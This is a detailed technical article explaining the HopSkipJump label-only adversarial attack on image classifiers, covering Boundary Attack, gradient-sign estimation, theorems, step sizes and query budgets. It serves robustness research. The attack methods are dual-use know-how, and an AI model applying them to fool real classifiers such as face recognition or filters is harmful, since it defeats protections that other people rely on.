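# The HopSkipJump attack: finding adversarial examples from labels alone, and its reliance on pixel distance

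## Attacking a classifier that returns only a label

HopSkipJump is an algorithm that alters an image so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, gives it a wrong label. It submits images to the classifier and uses only the returned labels to gradually shrink the alteration. Security researchers use it to test how well a classifier resists an attacker who cannot inspect its code or parameters.

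Such an attack aims to produce an adversarial example, which is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it while a person should still see the original content. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, a neural network for object recognition that may correctly label a photograph as a tiger cat, then label it as a bus after slight changes to the pixel values. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attacks of this general kind to 1988 and still lists defence against them as an open challenge. Training a network on adversarial examples helps defend it, but lowers its accuracy.

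In the example used from here on, an attacker has a photograph of a cat, which the classifier labels correctly, and wants the classifier to label it a fish. The photograph is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour channels, so it is a list of 150,528 numbers, and this count is the dimension d of the problem. This image size is the usual input size for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Image files store each number as a grey level from 0 to 255, and most papers rescale these to run from 0 to 1.

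### What the attacker can see

The task's difficulty depends mostly on what the attacker can see. An attacker who has the full model (the white-box setting) can compute a gradient, which gives the rate at which the fish score rises when each of the 150,528 numbers increases slightly. One backward pass through the network computes all of these rates. The attacker then shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the fish score, and repeats the process.

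Other services hide the model but return scores, such as 0.91 for cat and 0.002 for fish. In a score-based attack, the attacker changes the image slightly, submits it again and checks whether the fish score has gone up, say to 0.003. With enough of these trials, the attacker can still estimate the gradient.

A decision-based attack, also called a hard-label attack, uses only the classifier's top label. That label stays constant across large regions of the space of images, so its rate of change is zero almost everywhere. Small changes to a picture of a cat all return "cat" and reveal nothing. An answer of "fish" or "not fish" carries at most one bit. For this reason, *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer), which presents a later attack of the same type, describes access to only the top label as the most challenging case.

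Researchers disagree about how often attackers can see only a label. Brendel and colleagues wrote that real applications rarely expose scores, and named face identification, autonomous cars and voice assistants. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks, also mention face recognition tools that answer only "match" or "mismatch", but they find that most commercial prediction services return scores for a few top labels. Brendel and colleagues' own test fits that finding better than their claim. They attacked two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, which returned a score with each name it recognised, but they withheld the scores from their attack. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, treat partial scores and bare labels as separate settings, and they had partial scores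 to work with when they fooled Google's Cloud Vision service.

Label-only access is common but not universal. Label-only attacks also apply when a classifier returns scores, because the attacker can ignore them. Ignoring them can even work better. Suya and colleagues built the strongest attack they could for services that return a few top scores, and it still did worse than existing attacks that use only the label.

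Label-only attacks also get past defences that only hide the gradient. Defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, at first cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5% by pushing the network's output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient vanished. This does not stop an attack that never uses a gradient, and Brendel and colleagues needed alterations of fairly similar size to fool the network with and without the defence.

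### The problem in symbols

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack needs one chosen label, here "fish", which makes it harder.

Call the cat photograph x*, the original image. For any image x the classifier computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest one. The margin function S(x) measures how far the image is from getting the label the attacker wants:

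- targeted: S(x) = the fish score minus the highest score of any other class
- untargeted: S(x) = the highest score of any class except cat, minus the cat score

S is positive when the attacker has succeeded. The attacker cannot see S but can infer its sign from the label. This sign is the success indicator φ(x), which is +1 if the label is one the attacker wants and −1 if not. The images where S(x) = 0 form the decision boundary, which separates images labeled fish from all others.

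Two distances measure the size of the alteration. The ℓ2 distance between x and x* is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across all 150,528 numbers. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single difference. If the attacker shifts every number in the cat photograph by one grey level, the ℓ∞ distance is 1/255, or about 0.004, and the ℓ2 distance is about 1.5.

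The attacker then has to find an image x with φ(x) = +1 that is as close as possible to x*. The cat photograph x* fails this condition, and an ordinary photograph of a fish meets it but is far from x*. The best image is on the decision boundary, because from any image well inside the fish region, the attacker could move a little closer to the cat and still get "fish".

Each query submits one image and returns its label. Suya and colleagues list rate limits, fees and the wish not to arouse suspicion as limits on the number of queries. One exception is an encrypted model that runs on the attacker's own hardware, which the attacker can query as often as they like. Because queries are usually limited, papers report how small a distance an attack reaches within a given query budget, or how often it gets below a fixed distance within that budget. *GuidedRay* (2026), a targeted attack, uses the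 fixed-distance form, in which the attacker is given a target class, at least one image of that class, a maximum distance and a maximum number of queries. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) ranks label-only attacks among the most practical and most challenging of the attacks that work without access to the model.

### Boundary Attack

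Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, was the first effective label-only attack on large networks and natural photographs. It starts from an image that already has the wanted label and moves toward the original image, whereas most earlier attacks started from the original and moved away until the label changed.

For the cat, the starting point is any picture that the classifier labels as a fish. (An untargeted run can start from random noise, redrawn until the classifier calls it something other than a cat.) The starting picture is not yet an adversarial example, since people see a fish in it as well. From there the attack repeats a short cycle:

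1. Draw a random direction, with one Gaussian random number for each of the 150,528 values, and scale it to a small fraction δ of the current distance to the cat.
2. Bend this move so that it goes sideways, leaving the distance to the cat unchanged.
3. Submit the result. If the label is no longer "fish", discard the move and draw again.
4. If the label holds, take a small step straight towards the cat, by a fraction ε of the remaining distance, and submit that. Keep the new image if it is still a "fish".

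The picture thus wanders along the decision boundary, staying on the fish side, and gets closer to the cat. In one run that Brendel and colleagues show, the original is a tiger cat and the target label is "dalmatian". After about 10,000 queries, the picture looks clearly like a cat, with no visible trace of the dog, but the classifier still labels it a dalmatian.

The attack tunes both step sizes as it goes. A smooth boundary is nearly flat up close, so a small random sideways move from a point on it has about an even chance of landing on either side. If about half of the sideways moves keep the label, δ is small enough and the attack can raise it. If far fewer do, the attack shrinks δ. It adjusts ε in the same way, based on the share of inward steps that succeed, and has converged when ε approaches zero.

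This design makes the attack simple but slow. About half of the sideways queries fail by design, and the attack uses almost none of the information in them. If a move leaves the fish region, the boundary lies in that direction, and the opposite move would probably have stayed inside. Boundary Attack counts the failure towards the success rate that sets δ, but it doesn't use the direction to choose the next proposal.

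Successful moves also gain little. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given direction. Typically only about 1/388 of its length (one over the square root of the number of dimensions) lies along the useful direction, so a sideways move that keeps the label adds very little room for the step towards the cat.

A full run against ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, takes about 1.2 million queries per image, although Brendel and colleagues stress that finding a change too small to notice takes far fewer. They suggest that choosing new proposals based on which recent ones succeeded or failed might reduce the number of queries.

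### The same problem in watermarking

Researchers studying attacks on digital watermarks had been doing something similar for years. A digital watermark is an invisible pattern that a copyright owner adds to an image, and a detector reports whether the pattern is present. Someone who wants to remove the mark without spoiling the image, and who can run the detector but not look inside it, faces the cat-and-fish problem with the labels "marked" and "unmarked". Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) compared the two problems in *Fraternal Twins* and found the same optimisation in both, a search for the smallest change that flips the output. In their account, the two research communities had worked in parallel without noticing.

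Maho and colleagues trace the techniques in today's label-only attacks to watermarking papers from 1997 onwards, including binary search to reach the boundary and gradient estimation once there. The watermarking attack most similar to HopSkipJump comes from *The blind Newton sensitivity attack* (Comesaña, Pérez-Freire and Pérez-González, 2006) and was designed to need only the detector's binary output. As Quiring and colleagues describe it, the attack picks a random direction and uses binary search to find where the detector's output flips along it. Then it changes one value of that direction slightly, finds the boundary again and records how the distance to the starting image has changed. Repeating this for every value gives a gradient, which the attack uses to find a closer point on the boundary. If the boundary is flat, one round is enough.

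Maho and colleagues call HopSkipJump "very similar" to this older attack. That is fair for the overall plan, but the two attacks need very different numbers of queries to estimate a gradient. The watermark attack runs a separate boundary search for each value in the image. For the cat photograph, at ten queries a search, a single gradient would take about 1.5 million queries, more than Boundary Attack uses in a whole run.

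### HopSkipJump in outline

Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright, of the University of California, Berkeley, released HopSkipJump in April 2019 and published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2020. The first version of the paper called it Boundary Attack++, after Boundary Attack, the method it was meant to improve. Both attacks start from an image that already has the wanted label. HopSkipJump then repeats three steps. First, it blends the current "fish" image with the cat photograph and uses binary search to find the mixing weight α at which the label switches, where α = 0 gives the cat photograph and α = 1 gives the current image. Second, it queries the classifier at many points, each a tiny random step from that boundary point, and combines all the "fish" and "not fish" answers to estimate the direction in which S rises fastest. Third, it takes a larger step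 from the boundary point in that direction, halving the step if necessary until the classifier returns "fish". The next binary search starts from there and, if the estimate was good, ends at a boundary point closer to the cat photograph.

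## Estimating a gradient direction from yes-or-no answers

HopSkipJump also uses the directions of failed moves, which Boundary Attack throws away. From a point x on the decision boundary, it draws B random directions u, each of length 1. For each direction it submits the image x + δu, where δ is a small positive number, and records the success indicator φ (+1 or −1). These queries are the probes. The estimate v is the average of the directions, each multiplied by its answer:

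v = (1/B) × the sum over all B probes of φ(x + δu) · u

A direction that leads out of the fish region counts as evidence for the opposite direction. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) starts with B = 100 probes and increases B in proportion to the square root of the iteration number. No probe depends on the answer to another, so the attacker can send the whole batch at once. In Boundary Attack, the attacker has to wait for each label before choosing the next step.

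The average points along ∇S, the gradient of S. On the boundary S(x) = 0, so for a tiny step S(x + δu) is roughly δ times ∇S · u, where the dot marks the inner product. The answer φ is therefore + when u lies within 90° of the gradient and − when it does not. Each u has a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. Multiplying u by φ always makes the part along the gradient positive. The sign of φ doesn't depend on the part at right angles, so that part is equally likely to point either way after the multiplication, and over many probes these parts cancel.

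Only the direction of v means anything. If someone doubled S everywhere, no label would change, so labels cannot reveal how steep S is.

Four probes in two dimensions are enough to show the cancelling. Suppose the true gradient is (1, 0), so a probe returns + whenever its first coordinate is positive.

| Probe angle | u | Answer | φ · u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | (0.87, 0.50) | + | (0.87, 0.50) |
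| 100° | (−0.17, 0.98) | − | (0.17, −0.98) |
| 200° | (−0.94, −0.34) | − | (0.94, 0.34) |
| 290° | (0.34, −0.94) | + | (0.34, −0.94) |

In the last column, the first coordinate is positive in all four rows, and the second coordinates partly cancel. The average is (0.58, −0.27), which is 25° off the true direction. More probes would bring the average closer.

### The bias from a curved boundary

The argument above treats the boundary as flat. A real boundary curves, and some probes then return the wrong sign. Theorem 2 of Chen and colleagues limits the damage. Write E[v] for the estimate averaged over infinitely many probes. Then

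cos(angle between E[v] and ∇S) ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

Here d is the dimension, ‖∇S‖ is the length of the gradient, and L is a smoothness constant. Between two nearby images, the gradient changes by at most L times the distance between them. The number of probes does not appear because the theorem is about bias, the error that remains however many queries the attacker makes. As δ goes to zero, the right-hand side goes to 1 and the bias vanishes.

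The proof treats each direction u as a point on a sphere whose north pole is the gradient direction, and divides the sphere into two caps and a band. The value S(x + δu) is the slope term δ∇S · u plus a curvature term of magnitude at most ½Lδ². If ∇S · u is above ½Lδ, the slope term outweighs the curvature term, so the answer is + whatever the shape of the boundary. These directions form a cap around the north pole. If ∇S · u is below −½Lδ, the answer is always −, which gives a matching cap around the south pole. Between the caps is a thin band around the equator, where the answer can depend on the curvature.

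Every answer inside the caps matches the flat case, so all the bias comes from the band. Chen and colleagues show that the band can shift E[v] by at most 3p, where p is the share of the sphere it covers. On a flat boundary, E[v] has length about √(2/(πd)), the average size of a random unit vector's component along a fixed direction. The relative error is therefore at most 3p divided by that length, and the cosine falls below 1 by at most about half the square of this ratio.

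The factor d² comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Most of the surface lies close to the equator, so the share covered by a band of fixed width there grows in proportion to √d. The useful signal shrinks as 1/√d. The ratio of the share to the signal therefore grows in proportion to d, and it appears squared in the theorem.

Two later papers tighten this result. *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) lowers the constant from 9/8 to 1/2, a minor improvement. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) improves the bound more. For probes at right angles to one another, its loss from curvature grows with δ²d, as long as the loss is small, rather than with δ²d² as in Theorem 2. Theorem 2 is looser because it in effect lets every probe in the band err by its full length in the same direction, which random probes cannot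 do. On ImageNet, the *QEBA* bound permits probes several hundred times longer for the same guaranteed loss.

### How large a probe to send

If curvature were the only concern, the smallest possible δ would be best. In ordinary numerical differentiation, the best step is about as small as rounding error allows. HopSkipJump needs a larger δ because its binary search for the boundary stops slightly short, on the fish side. If the probes are much shorter than this remaining distance, the model labels them all "fish", which gives no information about the gradient's direction.

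The effect of the offset depends on its size relative to how far a probe moves along the gradient. A probe of length δ typically moves only δ/√d in that direction, as with Boundary Attack's random moves. Chen and colleagues' bound on the share of probes that cross the boundary implies that fewer than 1% get the label "not fish" once the offset is three times this typical movement.

They therefore tie the two settings together. For the ℓ2 version they stop the search when the offset is at most the current distance to the original divided by d^1.5, and they set

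δ = distance / d

With these choices, a probe's typical movement along the gradient is also distance/d^1.5. At worst, the offset equals this movement, and about 84% of the probes return "fish" while 16% do not, which is uneven but still informative. This choice of δ also removes d from Theorem 2, because δ²d² becomes the squared distance.

These probes are extremely small. If the current image is at an ℓ2 distance of 40 from the cat photograph, δ is about 0.00027, and a single pixel value typically changes by about 0.0002 of a grey level. An attacker can send changes this small only if nothing rounds the image on the way to the model.

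Appendix B of the paper tests the choice of probe size δ on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet. Chen and colleagues had the model, so they could compute the true gradient and measure the cosine of the angle between it and the estimate. They compared five probe sizes, spaced by factors of ten, at iterations 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. The middle size gave the highest cosine on average. The appendix calls it the proposed choice, but it is ten times the size set by equation 15, given above. The equation 15 size was the second smallest of the five and gave a lower cosine on average.

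That result fits the theory better than the recommended setting does. A probe ten times longer makes the leftover offset almost irrelevant, and if the bound in *QEBA* is the better guide, the extra curvature does little harm. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021), a version of the attack for classifiers with noisy labels, raised δ from distance/d all the way to the full distance and loosened the binary search to keep the ratio of δ to search error fixed. On noise-free classifiers, the attack performed about equally well over most of this range. Chen and colleagues had varied δ while keeping the search precision fixed, and saw the cosine fall on both sides of the best value. Together, the two experiments suggest that the ratio of probe size to search error matters much more than the probe size itself, until the probe is so long that the boundary's curvature becomes the main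 source of error.

### Subtracting the average answer

An uneven split of answers also adds noise. If x were so far inside the fish region that all four probes in the table returned +, the plain average would be the average of the four random directions, (0.02, 0.05). That average points 65° away from the gradient only because of which directions were drawn.

Chen and colleagues fix this with a baseline. They compute the mean answer m over the batch and subtract it from each answer before averaging:

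v = 1/(B − 1) × the sum over all B probes of (φ(x + δu) − m) · u

If all four probes return +, then m = 1 and every weight is zero. The estimate is therefore zero, which is correct because the four answers contain no information about direction. If 84 of 100 probes return "fish", m is 0.68, so each "fish" gets a weight of 0.32 and each "not fish" a weight of −1.68. The rarer answers get more weight and are more informative.

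Subtracting m does not change the estimate's average direction, because the random directions average to zero, but it does reduce the scatter. Theorem 3 states that the variance falls whenever the mean answer is further from zero than about 1/√B, which for 100 probes means a split more uneven than about 55 to 45. The theorem's formula gives a relative reduction in variance of roughly 4m², which cannot be right, since it exceeds 100% once m passes one half. The error arises because the proof measures the imbalance by the share of + answers, while the theorem's statement uses the mean of the +1 and −1 answers. With this corrected, the reduction is about m².

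The baseline's benefit depends on the offset. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues omit the baseline and describe its effect as slight, but they derive a formula for how the plain estimate degrades away from the boundary. The table below applies that formula, then repeats the calculation with the noise reduced by the baseline. The last two columns show how many probes are needed to match the accuracy of one probe exactly on the boundary.

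| Offset, in typical probe movements | Probes returning "fish" | Probes needed, plain average | Probes needed, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 98% | 55 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 8,100 | 44 |

With the settings of equation 15, the offset never exceeds the value in the second row, so the baseline helps only modestly. It becomes valuable when the probes are too short for the precision of the search. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the baseline also raised the cosine most when δ was badly chosen and the answers were mostly yes or mostly no.

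### How accurate the estimate is

Theorem 2 assumes infinitely many probes, but an attacker sends a few hundred. The error from this small sample is far larger than the bias. Chen and colleagues give no formula for the resulting cosine, but a short calculation gives one.

Assume that x lies exactly on the boundary and that the boundary is flat at the scale of the probes. Along the gradient, the average v has a component of about √(2/(πd)), as above. At right angles to the gradient, v is an average of B random vectors of length close to 1, and such an average has a length of about 1/√B. The cosine is the first length divided by the length of the whole vector, which gives

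expected cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + πd/(2B))

| Probes B | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

A cosine of 0.02 corresponds to an angle of almost 89°, so HopSkipJump's first batch of 100 probes on the cat photograph gives a direction almost perpendicular to the gradient. The batches grow with each iteration, but the estimate improves slowly. By iteration 60 a batch has about 775 probes, and the expected cosine is 0.37 on CIFAR-10 and still only 0.06 on ImageNet. While the cosine is small, it grows with √(B/d), so doubling it takes four times as many probes.

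Published theory agrees with this calculation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive the same formula, with d − 1 in place of d, as the limit for large d and B. For probes at right angles to one another, *QEBA* gives an expected cosine of c√(B/d), where c is a constant between 2/π and 1, and estimates it at only about 0.02 for ImageNet with 100 probes. *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves bounds with the same √(B/d) scaling for a wider family of estimators that includes HopSkipJump's.

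In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proved what they believe is the first bound that holds with high probability for a finite batch, and so shows the effect of the batch size B. The bound also includes a term for the offset from the boundary. Its sampling error grows with d²/B, so an attacker on CIFAR-10 would need tens of millions of probes before it guaranteed even a positive cosine. The bound confirms that more probes help and that a larger dimension hurts, but it is far too pessimistic to predict what 100 probes achieve.

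Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive the most exact result in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*. They study Sign-OPT, a related attack that also averages random directions weighted by one-bit answers, and give formulas for the mean and mean square of the cosine when the probes are at right angles to each other. Random probes in high dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the results apply to them too. For 100 probes, the formulas give a mean of 0.0206 and a standard deviation of about 0.0016 on ImageNet, and 0.144 and 0.011 on CIFAR-10.

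Much of this inaccuracy would remain if the classifier returned scores. Each probe would then show how much S changed, not only whether it rose or fell. The best estimate would be the projection of the true gradient onto the space that the probes span, a known result that Ma and colleagues restate. Its expected cosine is about √(B/d), or 0.026 for 100 probes on ImageNet, compared with 0.021 from labels. An attacker with labels therefore needs about π/2, or 1.57, times as many probes as one with scores for the same accuracy. This comparison ignores the steepness of S, which can be estimated only from scores, but the omission matters little to an attacker. *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019), on score-based attacks, points out that attacks usually normalise the gradient and so depend only on its direction.

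A label-only attack is difficult more because of the input's high dimension than because the attacker lacks the model's scores. This is true only at the decision boundary, and the attacker must first use queries to reach it.

### Why a nearly perpendicular direction still helps

The estimated direction is only weakly aligned with the true gradient, but the cosine between them is reliably positive. With 100 probes, the mean cosine under Ma and colleagues' formulas is about 13 standard deviations above zero on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, a single random direction has a cosine of about 0.002 in magnitude, and the attacker does not know its sign. Combining 100 probes gives a cosine about ten times as large, with a known sign.

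The large perpendicular part of the estimate does little harm, because on a nearly flat boundary it only moves the image sideways. Suppose the current image is 40 away from the cat photograph, and the boundary is a flat sheet that passes the cat at a distance of 1. The attack takes a step of length 1 along an estimate with a cosine of 0.02. This step lifts the image 0.02 above the sheet and moves it almost 1 sideways. The sideways direction is essentially random, so it is nearly at right angles to the line to the cat, and by Pythagoras the move increases the distance only from 40 to about 40.01.

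The cat is 1 below the sheet and the image is now 0.02 above it, so the straight line from the image to the cat crosses the sheet after about 2% of its length. The attack can move the image to that crossing and keep the label "fish". This cuts the distance from 40 to about 39.2, a reduction much larger than the 0.02 rise. With the exact gradient, the same step would have cut the distance to about 20. The poor estimate loses most of that potential gain, but every repetition still brings the image closer to the cat.

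The example depends on a flat boundary. If the boundary curves, a long sideways move can leave the fish region before the small rise makes up for it, so a poor estimate also limits how far the attack can safely step.

An attacker could instead use more probes to get better estimates. By the formula above, reaching a cosine of 0.5 on ImageNet takes about 79,000 probes, far more than most query budgets allow for a whole run. Even modest increases seem to bring no net gain. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied HopSkipJump's default number of probes by factors from one to five, each iteration made more progress, but the results for a given total number of queries were about the same.

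## The loop: reach the boundary, step away from it, return closer

One estimate moves the image only part of the way to the cat, so HopSkipJump repeats its three steps in a loop (Algorithm 2 in Chen and colleagues' paper; the binary search is Algorithm 1). In iteration t, the binary search ends at a boundary point x_t, and the attack estimates a direction v from 100√t probes around that point. It then steps along v. The first step size it tries is the distance from x_t to the cat photograph, divided by √t, and it halves this size until the label is "fish".

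After the last iteration, the attack runs one more binary search and outputs the result. The ℓ∞ version uses the same loop but steps along the signs of v and returns by limiting the change to each pixel.

### The starting image

For an untargeted run, Chen and colleagues blend the original photograph with uniform random noise and raise the share of noise until the classifier mislabels it. For a targeted run, they take a random test image of the target class, which here is any photograph of a fish.

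The starting image needs only the right label, but it affects where the attack ends because it determines which part of the boundary the first binary search reaches, and later iterations move along the boundary from there. Chen and colleagues warn that a targeted run from an arbitrary photograph may get trapped in a bad local minimum, a boundary point that is closer to the cat than its neighbours but farther than the best point elsewhere. They leave finding better starting images to future work.

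Finding a starting point can also use up a large share of a small query budget. The noise procedure comes from Foolbox, a Python library of attacks. According to Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, the documentation of an older version, the procedure tries up to 1,000 blending steps by default. The current documentation lists the same default for the procedure, now called a linear search. If the label first changes at 30% noise, that search takes about 300 queries. According to MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.hop_skip_jump_attack* (2019), MindArmour, a security toolbox for Huawei's MindSpore framework, instead uses binary search to find the noise share to within 0.001, which takes 10 queries.

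### Binary search to the boundary

The search starts with two mixing weights, α = 0 for the cat photograph and α = 1 for the current image. It submits the blend halfway between them. If the label is "fish", the midpoint becomes the upper end; otherwise, it becomes the lower end. Each query halves the gap, and the search stops when the gap is no larger than a threshold θ, which Chen and colleagues set to 1/d^1.5 for ℓ2 and 1/d² for ℓ∞.

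The search returns the upper end, which is the blend nearest the cat among those the classifier has labelled "fish". If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one crossing, but not necessarily the one nearest the cat.

### Why the attack first moves away

At the boundary point, any noticeable move straight towards the cat changes the label, so a second binary search would achieve nothing. The attack must first move deeper into the fish region, which usually takes it farther from the cat.

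An example in two dimensions shows why this helps. The original image is at (0, 0), and the classifier returns "fish" whenever the first coordinate is above 1. The boundary is a vertical line, the gradient points along (1, 0) everywhere, and the closest boundary point is (1, 0), at distance 1. Suppose the attack's gradient estimate is exact and the first binary search ends at (1, 3).

| Iteration t | Boundary point | Distance | Step length | After the step | α on return |
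|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | 3.16 | 3.16 | (4.16, 3) | 0.24 |
| 2 | (1, 0.72) | 1.23 | 0.87 | (1.87, 0.72) | 0.53 |
| 3 | (1, 0.39) | 1.07 | 0.62 | (1.62, 0.39) | 0.62 |
| 4 | (1, 0.24) | 1.03 | | | |

The first step increases the distance from 3.16 to 5.13. The return to the boundary then multiplies both coordinates by 0.24, which brings the first coordinate from 4.16 back to 1. The step did not change the second coordinate, so the return cuts it from 3 to 0.72. Together, the two moves bring the image along the boundary towards the closest point.

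If the boundary is flat and lies at distance h from the original, a step of length ξ along the exact gradient multiplies the remaining sideways offset by h/(h + ξ). Longer steps are always better in this setting, and an extremely long one would land almost exactly on the closest point. Real attacks need shorter steps because the boundary curves and the estimated direction is inaccurate.

### Theorem 1

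Chen and colleagues prove a convergence result for the loop when it uses the exact gradient. They measure progress by r, the cosine of the angle between the line from x* to x_t and the gradient at x_t. At the boundary point closest to x*, that line meets the boundary at a right angle, so r = 1. In the example above, r rises from 0.32 to 0.81, 0.93 and 0.97.

Theorem 1 says that if the step length is

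ξ_t = (distance from x_t to x*) × t^(−q), with 1/2 < q < 1,

then 0 ≤ 1 − r ≤ c · t^(q−1) for some constant c. The right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the image approaches a stationary point, where small moves along the boundary no longer change the distance to first order.

The proof follows the squared distance to the original. Write η for t^(−q), the step as a share of the distance. Once η is small enough, an iteration multiplies the squared distance by at most

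1 − c₁(η/r)(1 − r²) + c₂η²

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The middle term is the gain, which disappears as r approaches 1. The last term limits the loss from the length of the step and the curvature of the boundary. The distance can never fall below that of the closest boundary point, so if the losses have a finite sum, the gains must have one too. The losses add up like t^(−2q), which has a finite sum only when q is above 1/2. The steps must also shrink slowly enough that their relative lengths have an infinite sum, which requires q to be at most 1. The gains can then stay finite only if r keeps coming back close to 1.

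The proof has a gap at the end. Its last step is that the terms must shrink faster than 1/t because their sum is finite, which is true of steadily decreasing terms but not in general. Without that step, the proof shows that the bound holds at infinitely many iterations, but perhaps not at every one.

Even a repaired theorem would cover a different algorithm than the one people run. It assumes the exact gradient, while the first estimate on ImageNet has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the true gradient. It also covers only the ℓ2 distance and two classes. With more classes, S contains a maximum over several scores and has a kink wherever the maximum switches from one class to another, so it isn't twice differentiable, which the theorem requires it to be. A stationary point can also be a poor local minimum, or not a minimum at all.

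The exponent q is also mismatched, because Algorithm 2 divides the distance by √t, which makes q exactly 1/2, just outside the permitted range. The losses then add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., a sum that grows without limit but very slowly, reaching only 4.5 after 50 iterations. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply, but this probably matters little in a run of ordinary length.

### How long the step should be

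A longer step is not always better when the direction is an estimate. In the ImageNet example from the previous section, the cat lies 1 below a flat boundary, the image is 40 away, and the estimate has a cosine of 0.02. That example used a step of length 1, but Algorithm 2 would start with a step of 40. This step raises the image 0.8 above the boundary and moves it almost 40 sideways, which puts it 56.6 from the cat. Returning to the boundary divides that distance by 1.8, giving 31.4. The best step in this case has length 32 and gives 31.2, which is only slightly closer.

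The same geometry gives a general formula. For a flat boundary at distance h from the original, an image at distance D and an estimate with cosine c, the best step length is

c(D² − h²) / (h(1 − c²))

This falls to zero as D approaches h. Near the closest point, the distance can shrink only slightly further, and almost all of a poorly aimed step is sideways error.

The rule of distance/√t shrinks more slowly than that. At iteration 50 on ImageNet, the expected cosine is about 0.055. If the image is at distance 1.1 and the closest point is at 1, the best step has length 0.011, but the rule gives 0.16. The image then returns to the boundary at 1.109, slightly farther away than before. Algorithm 2 would accept this because it checks only that the label holds, not that the distance has fallen. It also outputs the last boundary point, even if an earlier one was closer. An implementer can keep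 the closest boundary point found so far without extra queries.

The attack halves the step because a long one can cross a curved boundary and leave the fish region. If the estimate has a positive cosine with the gradient of S, a short enough step stays inside, because S rises along it at first. Halving also ends when the estimate points the wrong way. The boundary point is slightly inside the fish region, so a step shorter than that offset keeps the label, although the iteration then makes no progress.

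In Appendix B, Chen and colleagues compared seven ways of choosing the step length. They used the CIFAR-10 setup from their probe-size test and measured the median ℓ2 distance for a given number of queries. In every case, they halved the step until the resulting image was still adversarial.

| Step length before halving | Result |
|---|---|
| distance/√t | lowest distances |
| distance/t | slightly slower |
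| distance, with no decay | slightly slower |
| best of a grid of lengths | costly at first, later similar to distance/√t |
| 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0, fixed | worse |

Scaling the step with the distance seems to matter more than the exact decay. The three rules that scale with distance have q equal to 1/2, 1 and 0, and Theorem 1 covers none of these exponents. The experiment supports the square-root rule on small images, but it does not show whether an exponent such as 0.6 would do better.

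The grid search does check distances, which is why it needs more queries. MindSpore's version tries 20 step lengths between 0.0001 and 1 times the distance, runs a binary search from each step that keeps the label, and picks the result closest to the original. On ImageNet this takes up to 540 queries per iteration, compared with about 27 for a single accepted step and its return.

### How many iterations a query budget buys

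The query counts below are calculated from the published settings, not measured. A binary search that starts with a gap of 1 and stops at 1/d^1.5 takes 1.5 × log₂ d queries, rounded up. For ℓ2, that is 26 queries on ImageNet and 18 on CIFAR-10, so an image with 49 times as many values needs only eight more queries per search. For ℓ∞, the search stops at 1/d², which takes 35 queries on ImageNet and 24 on CIFAR-10.

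The last ten or so of those 35 queries are of doubtful use because their answers depend mostly on rounding. They narrow the gap to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, but in single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, neighbouring numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart.

The probes use far more queries than the searches. The table is for an ℓ2 attack on ImageNet, assuming one query to test each step, a final binary search and a starting image that takes no queries.

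| Query budget | Iterations completed | Probes in the last iteration | Last step, as a share of the distance | Queries spent on binary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 223 | 45% | 16% |
| 5,000 | 16 | 400 | 25% | 9% |
| 25,000 | 49 | 700 | 14% | 5% |

Every halving adds a query, so a real run completes slightly fewer iterations. Because the batches keep growing, 25 times as many queries allow only about ten times as many iterations. With a budget of 1,000 queries, the attack can correct the starting image only five times, which strongly affects how early results look.

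The number of probes per iteration does not depend on image size, so an attacker on CIFAR-10 also gets five iterations from 1,000 queries, but with more accurate estimates.

The attack's running time also depends on how often it has to wait for a response. It waits once for a whole batch of probes, but during binary search it has to wait after every query. With one query per search step, the 1,000-query run in the table involves about 166 waits, 156 of them for binary search. Boundary Attack would wait about 1,000 times. According to Foolbox, a larger first batch saves time but may use queries less efficiently.

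### Slips in the published text

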